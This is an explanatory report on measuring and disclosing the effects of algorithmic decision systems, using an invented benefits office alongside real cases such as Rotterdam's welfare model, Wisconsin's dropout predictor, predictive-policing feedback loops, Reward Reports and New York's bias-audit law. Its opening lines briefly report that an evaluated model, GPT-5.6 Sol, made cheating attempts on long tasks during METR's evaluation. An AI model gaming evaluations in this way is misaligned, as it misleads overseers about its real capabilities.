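
The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

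Suppose the benefits office rewards caseworkers for errors found, and the monthly number rises from 30 to 38, but eight of the 38 errors are misspelled street names. The response is an increase of eight if misspellings count as errors, and zero if they don't. The office should write down what counts as an error before the test, and publish both figures if people could reasonably disagree about the definition.

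### What outsiders can test

What an auditor can learn depends on access.

| Access | Possible test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that volunteers share | Compare two rankings for the same person, as with Twitter | Which weight causes a difference |
| Sending questions or cases and reading the results | Change one input at a time | Responses in cases nobody thinks to try |
| The model file and past cases | Change any input for everyone, as with Rotterdam | What other weights would do |
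| Permission to change weights and run trials | Build a response matrix | Effects that nobody measures or that appear after the trial |

A charity could not safely send invented applications to the benefits office, because false claims may be illegal. It could instead ask the office to run test cases through a copy of the model. Failing that, the charity could ask real applicants to share their forms and results, though people who come to a charity are not typical applicants.

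Fuller access can take years. Lighthouse Reports sent records requests to agencies across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to provide the training data but accidentally left it in the code of a file of charts.

Outsiders who get access may also have to accept conditions. METR could question GPT‑5.6 Sol directly and read its unedited reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement its report needed OpenAI's approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

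The organisations that run these systems have the best access, but they don't always use it. Rotterdam had written code to check whether its model flagged some groups too often, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code. France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias.

### Measured responses in the benefits office

The office can now add a column for measured response to its metric table. Most of the entries come from two years of testing a doubled weight on money, and the entry for unequal checking comes from the test of working hours. Brackets show the 95% range where the office has calculated one.

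| Consideration | Measured response |
|---|---|
| Correct payments | No change detected, but the office could have missed one of up to about 2.5 percentage points |
| Money recovered | €900 more a month |
| Delay for honest applicants | 3 days longer (1.4 to 4.6), so it may exceed the guardrail of two days |
| Unequal rates of checking | Irregular hours double the chance of a check; no direct test of migration background |
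| Eligible people who withdraw | 4 more a month (about 1 to 7) |
| Caseworkers' time | 3 hours more a month, possibly by chance |
| Debts from errors found late | Incomplete until at least a year after the trial |
| Privacy of bank records | 1 more honest applicant a month, possibly by chance |
| Costs to landlords and charities | Unknown, because charities can't tell which weights led to a check |
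| Entitled people who never apply | Unknown, because there is no metric |
| Payments held after documents arrive | Unknown, because staff have not started recording them |

The office recovers about €225 more for each additional eligible person who gives up. The old reports covered only errors found and money recovered, so the council would have seen only the €900 gain and one fewer error found a month.

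## Measuring the effects of a deployed system

The response tests showed how the benefits office's results change when it adjusts its system. They did not show what the results would be without the system. For that, the office needs the system's average effect on each metric, which is the expected difference between an applicant's outcome with the system, Y(1), and her outcome under the baseline, Y(0):

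E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The cleaner got her money five weeks late, but no record shows when she would have got it if the office had left her application alone. The office has to estimate the missing outcome from other people. (Its figures are still invented.)

The baseline has to fit the question. Comparing the system with caseworkers who pick 100 applications by hand shows whether the model picks better than they do. This comparison can miss harm from the checks, because checks that caseworkers choose delay payments too. Measuring how the checks affect people requires comparing the system with no extra checks.

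### Random assignment

Random assignment, which the office used to test its weights, is also the most reliable way to compare the system with its baseline. It assumes that the office sticks to the assignment and tracks everyone's results, including those of people who withdraw, and that nobody's result depends on which group other people are in.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the risk score that software calculated for every defendant awaiting trial. The assignment ran for 30 months, and the researchers followed the defendants for two years. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall, and that defendants' behaviour also differed little. Judges were more lenient towards women when they saw the score, but treated men about the same whether or not they saw it.

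A similar trial in the benefits office would show whether caseworkers use the scores. If caseworkers ignored the scores, the trial would not show how a check affects an applicant. Liu and colleagues also warn that people who know they are in a trial may pay more attention to a tool than they normally would.

### How long a trial has to run

Suppose that 5% of applicants withdraw if the office makes no extra checks, and that the checks raise this to 6%, or ten more people a month. To detect the rise, the office exempts a random half of all applications from checks. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of applications needed in each group is then roughly

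*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the withdrawal rate and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The office needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0001 = 7,600 applications per group, which takes about 15 months at 500 a month. A more exact formula, which allows for the greater variation at 6%, gives about 8,150. Detecting a rise of half a point would take four times as many applications, or about five years.

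If the office finds no rise after three months, it has learned little, because a trial of 1,500 applications per group would miss a real one-point rise almost four times in five. Suppose a councillor initially thought a one-point rise and no rise were equally likely. She should still put the chance of a rise at about 45% after three months without a detectable rise, and at about 17% after 15 months without one.

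The trial is slow because most people in both groups would never have faced a check anyway. The office could instead flag 100 applications as usual and cancel a random half of the checks. If the ten extra withdrawals all come from flagged applicants, and 5% of these would have withdrawn without a check, checks raise their withdrawal rate from 5% to 15%. Detecting that increase takes about 16 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 144 applications per group, or three months. But the office would miss about 15 errors a month unless it did the cancelled checks after the first payment.

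### Staggered introduction

If councillors refuse to let chance decide who faces a check, the office could introduce the system one neighbourhood at a time. The current version already runs everywhere, so the office would have to do this with the new version or switch the old one off in stages.

Suppose the north of the city starts using the system in January and the south in July. Between autumn and spring, the withdrawal rate rises from 5% to 7% in the north and from 5% to 6% in the south. The estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the rate would have risen as much in the north as in the south if the north had not started early. The assumption is more plausible if the two rates moved together in earlier years, or if the office chose at random which neighbourhood went first.

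A change in the law can make such comparisons hard to interpret. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and normally to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without asking for money. Liu and colleagues describe a study that found judges more lenient afterwards, especially towards white defendants. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants almost alike. Afterwards, white defendants' short-term gains were 30% larger than Black defendants' in low-risk cases and 62% larger in moderate-risk ones. The score and the release rule took effect together, so the study does not show that the score alone caused the gap.

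With a staggered introduction, the office can measure some effects on people who never apply. If rumours about checks discourage them, applications should fall first in the neighbourhoods that start first. The office had no metric for this row of its table, so a fall in applications would be its first evidence of the effect. It would still need to find out how many of the people discouraged from applying were entitled to benefits.

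### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Applications that score 0.149 and 0.151 are almost identical, but only the higher-scoring one gets a check. If withdrawals jump at the threshold, the check probably caused the jump. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that withdrawals would otherwise change smoothly with the score, that nothing else changes at the same score, and that nobody can move an application across the threshold. A caseworker who can edit the inputs could violate the last assumption.

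Staff don't always follow the threshold. If the share of applicants who get a check rises from 10% just below the threshold to 90% just above it, and withdrawals rise by 8 percentage points, then a check raises withdrawals by an estimated 8 / 0.8 = 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to applicants near the threshold who would get a check if they scored above it but not if they scored below it. The cleaner, who scored 0.31, may react differently.

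### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's dropout prediction system illustrates what this design can and cannot establish. It uses more than 40 inputs to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, then labels the pupil's dropout risk as low, moderate or high. The state advises schools to help high-risk pupils first.

Perdomo and colleagues examined the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The system's AUC was 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen graduate has a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80% of the time.

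A pupil gets the high-risk label if her score plus a margin of about 0.03 falls below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils very close to that threshold. They estimated that labeling a pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised her chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

The result is therefore consistent with the label having no effect or a large benefit. The width of the interval implies that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 10 points or more. The study also compared two labels, so it does not measure the effect of the whole system.

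Perdomo and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to better graduation rates is a lack of effective help, because the pupils who need it are easy to find. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils with the worst scores from each model, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second. If some form of help added five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

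This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups. Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools. Another possible reason for the uncertain result is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to act on the labels.

A metric table for the system would need other rows besides the graduation estimate. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6, so a school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would help White pupils before others at equal risk. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil says that the system makes students of colour feel separated. The graduation estimate would include this harm only if it affected whether those students graduated.

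### Evaluations that found a benefit

The strongest evidence of a benefit that Liu and colleagues cite is the six-year trial at Georgia State University. The gain in graduation includes the effect of the advisers' work as well as the predictions. This fits the explanation from Wisconsin that predictions help only if effective support follows.

Before-and-after comparisons suggest that one system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, reduced deaths, but other changes in the hospital could have contributed. Another sepsis model, which is widely used, missed 67% of patients with the condition, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

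Liu and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole chain from inputs to scores, decisions and outcomes. In Dane County, the scores hardly changed decisions. In Wisconsin, the scores ranked pupils well, but the schools' responses to them may not have helped much. A more accurate model would not fix either problem. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing recipients more accurately.

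### Missing outcomes, spillovers and late results

The benefits office has labels only for the applications it checked, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid a loan.

Reviewing a random sample of cases shows how many errors are being missed, and the US tax authority, the IRS, has audited randomly chosen taxpayers for this purpose. The benefits office already reviews 50 random decisions a month, and about 45 of them concern applications it did not check. If these reviews find 12 errors among 540 such applications in a year, the error rate is 2.2%. The office is then missing about 20 errors a month among the 900 unchecked applications, though this estimate would typically be off by about six due to chance.

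Spillovers are effects on people outside the group that a trial assigns to the system. Suppose the system's checks delay payments to the assigned group by 12 days on average, and the extra work delays payments to the other group by two days. The trial will show a difference of ten days, which understates the first delay and misses the second. Assigning whole offices to each group, with separate staff, would avoid this. But a trial with eight offices gives much less precise results than one with thousands of independent applicants.

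Spillovers can reach well beyond a system's users. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) cites an argument that crime-prediction tools burden whole communities with high incarceration rates. A study that followed only defendants would miss that burden.

Harm can also move to where nobody measures it. If the office shortened its phone calls, it might save 20 hours a month while local charities spent 30 more hours answering applicants' questions. The office would record only the saving. Liu and colleagues give the example of hospitals that may avoid high-risk patients because they are ranked by how well their patients do.

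Some outcomes take years to appear. Wisconsin predicts graduation when pupils are in the eighth grade or younger, so it has to wait at least four years to find out whether helping them worked. By then, the model and the schools may have changed.

Researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for a later one. In 2014, the US Department of Education started a trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools that used a system. Perdomo and colleagues say the trial found no effect on the other outcomes it measured, such as suspensions and low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure. Absence and course failure are surrogates for graduation, so these results don't show that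 more pupils graduated.

A surrogate is safest when it captures the system's whole effect on the later outcome. Attendance would fail this test if a school phoned the parents of absent pupils and the pupils came back to class but still failed their exams. Pupils with good attendance graduate more often, but that alone doesn't show that raising attendance will raise graduation rates. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it treated faster replies to its letters as proof that fewer people lose their homes.

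### Predictions that change the data

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because publishing a forecast changes what people do. Machine-learning researchers call such an influence performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, define the risk of a model that influences its own data as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

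Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the data people produce once the model is in use, and Risk is the model's average error on those data. In ordinary machine learning, D would stay the same whatever the model predicted.

Suppose the benefits office publishes a forecast of the share of forms with errors, and a high forecast makes applicants more careful. The true share is 12% minus half the forecast. The office first forecasts 12%, and the share falls to 6%. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 6%, and the share rises to 9%. The next forecasts are 9%, 7.5% and 8.25%, approaching 8%. A forecast of 8% is still correct after the office publishes it.

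A model is stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that result from its use, so that retraining would not change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. The two researchers also show that retraining always leads to a stable model if people's behaviour changes little enough when the model changes, and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the example, each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 8%. If the true share fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, each round would move the forecast further away instead.

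A model is optimal here if it has the lowest error after deployment of all possible models. For a forecast θ and a true share μ, the average squared error is (θ − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The stable forecast of 8% has an average squared error of 0.074. The optimal forecast is 18.5%, although only 2.75% of forms then contain a mistake. This forecast is far too high, but its average squared error is 0.052 because almost every form is now correct and the outcomes vary less.

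Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the existing data, from steering, which changes people's behaviour, as the simulated news recommenders did. A forecast of 18.5% would have an error of 0.085 on the data from the stable forecast, so ordinary retraining would never choose it. But an office that tried many forecasts and kept the one with the lowest error after it was used could choose 18.5%.

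*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

A prediction may have to turn out wrong to be useful. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of school warning systems, because schools want pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating to graduate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy potentially paradoxical in such cases. If a school helped every pupil labelled high-risk to graduate, all those labels would look wrong. A model retrained on those results without a record of who had received help could rate such pupils as low-risk, and the school might then stop helping them.

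### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a city with one officer and two areas, A and B. The records work like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area of that colour.
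2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would give A about 48% of the patrols. But B gains balls slightly faster, so it gets more visits, which add still more balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%.

If crime rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on chance. Suppose the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B because officers used to patrol A more. The long-run split will probably be within about ten points of 60 to 40. The system cannot learn that the crime rates are equal, because it sends fewer officers to B and so records fewer crimes there.

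Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers go. Applying the formula of Ensign and colleagues to crime rates of 10% and 11% gives these results, assuming that reports match the true rates:

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The process can take a very long time to reach the end state the model predicts. With no reports, B's count must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of A's count to B's to halve. A system that always sends officers to the area with the most predicted crime could get stuck much sooner. Ensign and colleagues also cite a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, in which the commercial program PredPol kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods and its predictions moved away from the estimated true rates. Neither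 study measured what happened in a city that used such a system.

The benefits office has the same loop. If caseworkers rarely checked self-employed people in the past, the records contain few of their errors, so the model gives them low scores and the office still rarely checks them.

To break the loop, the office could use 90 checks on the applications with the highest scores and choose the other ten at random from the remaining 910. Each of those 910 has a 1 in 91 chance of being checked, so each random check counts 91 times in training. The office would find roughly one fewer error a month. It should keep its 50 random reviews out of training.

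### Designs for the benefits office

No single design covers the whole metric table. The office can combine several, and a few rows need only a count under each procedure.

| Consideration | How to estimate the effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Random assignment, with random reviews in both groups | Needs more than a year of reviews |
| Money recovered | Random assignment | A few large debts can distort the difference |
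| Delay for honest applicants | Cancel a random half of the checks | A shared queue can delay both groups |
| Unequal rates of checking | Let the model and caseworkers choose from the same applications | The office must estimate who is honest |
| Eligible people who withdraw | Cancel a random half of the checks | Misses people the system does not flag |
| Caseworkers' time | Random assignment, with hours logged for each application | Caseworkers may work differently during a trial |
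| Debts from errors found late | Random assignment, with at least a year of follow-up | The system may change before the results arrive |
| Privacy of bank records | Count requests for statements under each procedure | Other changes may affect the count if the procedures run at different times |
| Costs to landlords and charities | Staggered introduction | Charities may serve several neighbourhoods |
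| Entitled people who never apply | Staggered introduction, with a count of applications | Does not show who was entitled |
| Payments held after documents arrive | Random assignment, once recording starts | A shared queue can delay both groups |

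## Documents and laws that make the objective public

The benefits office knows that doubling the weight on money makes about four more eligible people withdraw each month. Applicants, charities and journalists will find out only if the office publishes that result. Several kinds of document and several laws could make it do so, but most of them ask little about what a system optimises. (The office's figures are still invented.)

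### Model cards and Reward Reports

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, often with separate results for different groups. A card for the office's original model would report that it is 91% accurate and finds 30 errors a month, but could leave out that honest applicants wait five weeks or that staff have a target for money recovered.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document about a system's objective. They give three reasons why publishing a new model card after every update would not be enough. Updates can change a system's effects on people and undo earlier work to reduce harm. Model cards don't record why designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would show those expectations were wrong. And people often use a model through an interface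 that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

A Reward Report has six parts. The benefits office might fill them in like this for the version that ranks applications by a weighted sum:

| Part | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | Find errors and recover money with little staff time; monitor delay and withdrawals |
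| Institutional interface | Affects applicants, landlords and charities; applicants can contest a check by phone |
| Implementation | €1,000 counts as much as one error, and 20 hours of work cancel out one error |
| Evaluation | Doubling the weight on money adds about four withdrawals a month |
| System maintenance | Review every six months, or at once if the average delay rises by more than two days |

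Under the template, designers list the metrics in the reward and any others they use to tune the system by hand, so the office would have to disclose its staff targets too. They also list "oversight metrics", which the organisation monitors but keeps out of the reward, and explain why each was left out. They have to compare their approach with alternatives such as fixed rules, explain how they scaled the terms of the reward, and say which effects on the outside world the system ignores. They record each update and the reason for it in a changelog.

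### What two example reports reveal

Gilbert and colleagues used Meta's public documents and help from the team that built BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022, to fill in the template for it. Their report lists three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from users' feedback, and combining the two within safety limits. It notes that Meta could change the priority of these goals after launch, and that some measures of success were still undecided.

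Other entries are also unsettled. One part lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as performance metrics, while another describes the reward as minimising safety risk, and neither gives weights. The entry on how the parts of the reward are measured is blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the chatbot or what would prompt it to revise the system, and by January 2023 the changelog listed no updates. Readers can't tell from a blank entry whether Meta had no answer or had one it did not publish, but they can see what to ask about.

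The report is more informative about the weakness of users' votes. Users reacted positively to only 4% of the largest version's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. If they vote only on very good or very bad messages, the chatbot could be much less helpful than the votes suggest. Meta planned to use this feedback in training, so the gap could also affect later versions.

A second example imagines that California uses a learning system to smooth traffic at a motorway exit. This report does give the weights. At each moment the reward is

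25 − |25 − *v*| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − *h*_i, 0)

where *v* is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and *h*_i is the gap, in seconds, between self-driving car *i* and the vehicle ahead. A car that follows half a second too closely costs 0.05 points, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. A reader could object that safe distances hardly count. The designers could answer that a collision ends the simulation and forfeits all later reward. Without the formula, neither side could make its argument.

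These examples show that researchers can complete the template, sometimes with a developer's help. They are not evidence that organisations have adopted it, because Gilbert and colleagues wrote the BlenderBot report themselves and the traffic system's deployment is hypothetical.

### Canada's impact score

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards.

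| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The answers to the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. The answers about safeguards, such as consultation and ways to appeal, add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. If a department gets at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

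Suppose the benefits office were a Canadian department and its system had a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, the department would deduct 15% from the raw score, leaving 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system would drop to Level II. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as those for peer review and human involvement in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final version on a government portal. They must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

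Officials who don't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score, an instruction that could hide side effects. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it gives an office a lower risk score for harms it hasn't investigated. If the office had never investigated two harms worth three points each, its raw score would be 84 instead of 90, and the system would fall to Level II even without any safeguards.

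Outsiders can still use the published results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise work on benefit claims give it a raw score of 30 and a Level I rating, with no peer review or notice required. A charity that thinks the order of work affects claimants can challenge that rating. Comparing scores over time is harder because the questions change. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* entry describes an earlier version of the questionnaire, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

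### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations such as banks and insurers that use certain other systems. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, the assessment must cover how the organisation will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. The organisation then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

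This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office were in the EU and its system counted as high-risk, it could run the current version until 2030 without an assessment.

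The Omnibus also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for them. Organisations that use high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The benefits office could use such data to test how its system treats people with a migration background, but the new provision does not require it to.

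Annex IV of the AI Act requires the developer's technical documentation to state what a high-risk system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its parameters are. That documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify systems, so a councillor or an applicant may never see it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could comply by writing that it favours posts likely to start conversations, without saying how much weight it gives a reply relative to a like. The largest platforms also have to assess and report on risks such as harm to fundamental rights.

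### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must commission an independent audit each year, publish it on their websites and tell candidates that they use the software. The audit compares selection rates by race and gender. For example, if a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, its impact ratio for women is 35 / 50 = 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

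The audit does not describe what the tool optimises. It also has no human baseline, because employers don't have to report how evenly their recruiters select people.

| Document | Does it have to show weights? | Does it have to show considerations outside the objective? | Does it have to show measured side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (voluntary) | No | No, though some discuss ethical concerns | No, only performance |
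| Reward Report (voluntary) | It asks how designers scaled the terms | Yes, as oversight metrics | It asks for unexpected behaviour after launch |
| Canada's assessment | Not among its published topics | Yes, as possible impacts | No, but departments have to monitor outcomes |
| AI Act, Article 27 | No | Yes, as risks to fundamental rights | No, only expected harm |
| Digital Services Act | No, only reasons for relative importance | Only the largest platforms, as risks | No fixed set of measurements |
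| Local Law 144 | No | Only race and gender | Selection rates by group, without a baseline |

### Why missing audits are hard to interpret

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested Local Law 144 about five months after it took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent the notice by email, hidden the audit on an obscure page, or decided not to publish it. It may also have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.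 Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit.

The title of *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The compliance rate was 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used covered software, 23% if 78 did, and 5% if all 391 did. The study's data are not enough to determine which rate is closest to the truth.

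The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results kept them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below 0.8, which supports the second explanation. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish, since the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that reveals discrimination could lead to much more expensive lawsuits.

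In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one. Possible violations do not give a rate of non-compliance, but these suggest that the agency missed cases.

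According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement relies mainly on complaints, and candidates who don't know that software screened them have little reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

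The city's list of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. A spokesperson said this year's list contained a record number, which could mean that agencies are using more tools or reporting more of the ones they already had.

### Arguments against disclosure

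Publishing a system's objective is less risky than publishing its inputs, which people could use to game the system. If the benefits office announced that irregular hours double the chance of a check, some applicants might claim to work regular hours. But an applicant can't do much with the knowledge that €1,000 counts as much as one error. The office could publish its weights and their effects, keep the threshold private, and choose some checks at random so that nobody could be sure of avoiding one.

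But when the inputs are private, outsiders cannot check them for problems. Without seeing the list, they could not have noticed that the inputs to the Dutch student-grant algorithm carried information about migration background. The risk of gaming is greater on social media. X once revealed that replies count far more than likes, and anyone who knows this can write posts to provoke replies. Secrecy does not prevent gaming by insiders, such as the Wells Fargo employees who knew their own sales targets.

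Companies may also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and may withhold information from the organisations that buy their software as well as from the public. *Null Compliance* notes that most employers rent hiring tools, and that they and their auditors usually lack access to the tools' training data and internal workings. Canada's guidance tells departments to consider how trade secrets could limit their ability to test a system. A buyer can negotiate for access before signing a contract, and can then publish the system's measured effects without publishing its code.

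Another compromise is to show the details only to a regulator, as the AI Act does with technical documentation. This protects secrets, but the public then depends on the regulator's skill and effort, and the Comptroller's review shows how much an agency can miss.

The evidence from New York best supports a third objection, that disclosure can become paperwork without consequences. Journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that Local Law 144 is "absolutely toothless". An employer can publish an audit showing a large gap between groups and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. *Null Compliance* found that the law was also of limited value to job seekers, partly because the information was hard to find and use.

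Supporters of disclosure can reply that these failures come from the law's design. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, there is no central register of audits, and employers who publish bad results risk being sued. Canada avoids the first two problems by making its assessment mandatory for departments and publishing the results on one portal. Departments also have duties that depend on the scores, but a published score doesn't show that those duties improved anyone's treatment.

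Detailed disclosure has helped outsiders find specific faults. For example, the journalists who obtained Amsterdam's code and documents could question its threshold, which they could not have done from a summary of the city's aims. Someone also needs the power to act on such a finding. The council could refuse to renew the budget for the benefits office's system until the office explains why a higher weight on money may break the two-day limit on extra delay.

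## How decision-makers read and act on several metrics

The director of the benefits office has to decide whether to keep the doubled weight on money that her staff have tested for two years. The version under test ranks applications by the chance of an error, the expected sum recovered and the expected hours of work. (The office and all its figures are still invented.)

| Consideration | Metric | Does the system observe it? | Is it in the objective? | Monthly change with the doubled weight |
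|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | Share of random reviews with the right amount | No, but it predicts errors | Only as errors found | None detected, but the office could have missed up to about 2.5 points |
| Money recovered | Euros repaid | No, but it predicts them | Yes | €900 more |
| Delay for honest applicants | Average days late after a check that finds no error | No | No | 3 days longer (1.4 to 4.6) |
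| Unequal rates of checking | Share of honest applicants checked in each group | No, but working hours carry information about migration background | No | Unknown; irregular hours already double the chance of a check |
| Eligible people who withdraw | Telephone sample of people who withdrew | No | No | 4 more (about 1 to 7) |
| Caseworkers' time | Hours logged per check | No, but it predicts them | Yes | 3 hours more in total, possibly by chance |
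| Debts from errors found late | Euros owed because of errors over six months old | No | No | Incomplete for at least another year |
| Privacy of bank records | Honest applicants who had to show statements | No | No | 1 more, possibly by chance |
| Costs to landlords and charities | Hours charities spend on held payments | No | No | Unknown |
| Entitled people who never apply | None | No | No | Unknown |
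| Payments held after documents arrive | Days from last document to payment | No | No | Unknown, because recording has not started |

The system optimises three metrics, one of them only through a proxy. Money went up as intended, but errors found fell from 30 to 29 a month. Delay and withdrawals both got worse, although the objective doesn't reward the system for changing them. The office has a guardrail for delay but only monitors withdrawals.

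Five rows have no result yet, and the director shouldn't read them as zeros. The table compares the doubled weight only with the original, so she has to wait for the office's longer trials to learn whether either version is better than caseworkers choosing by hand.

### Four ways to show a trade-off

Her staff could show her the choice as a single score, a dashboard, a chart of achievable combinations or a few individual cases. The office's weight tests provide four versions to compare. The last row is a prediction made by adding up the separate effects.

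| Weights | Money recovered | Eligible people who withdraw | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
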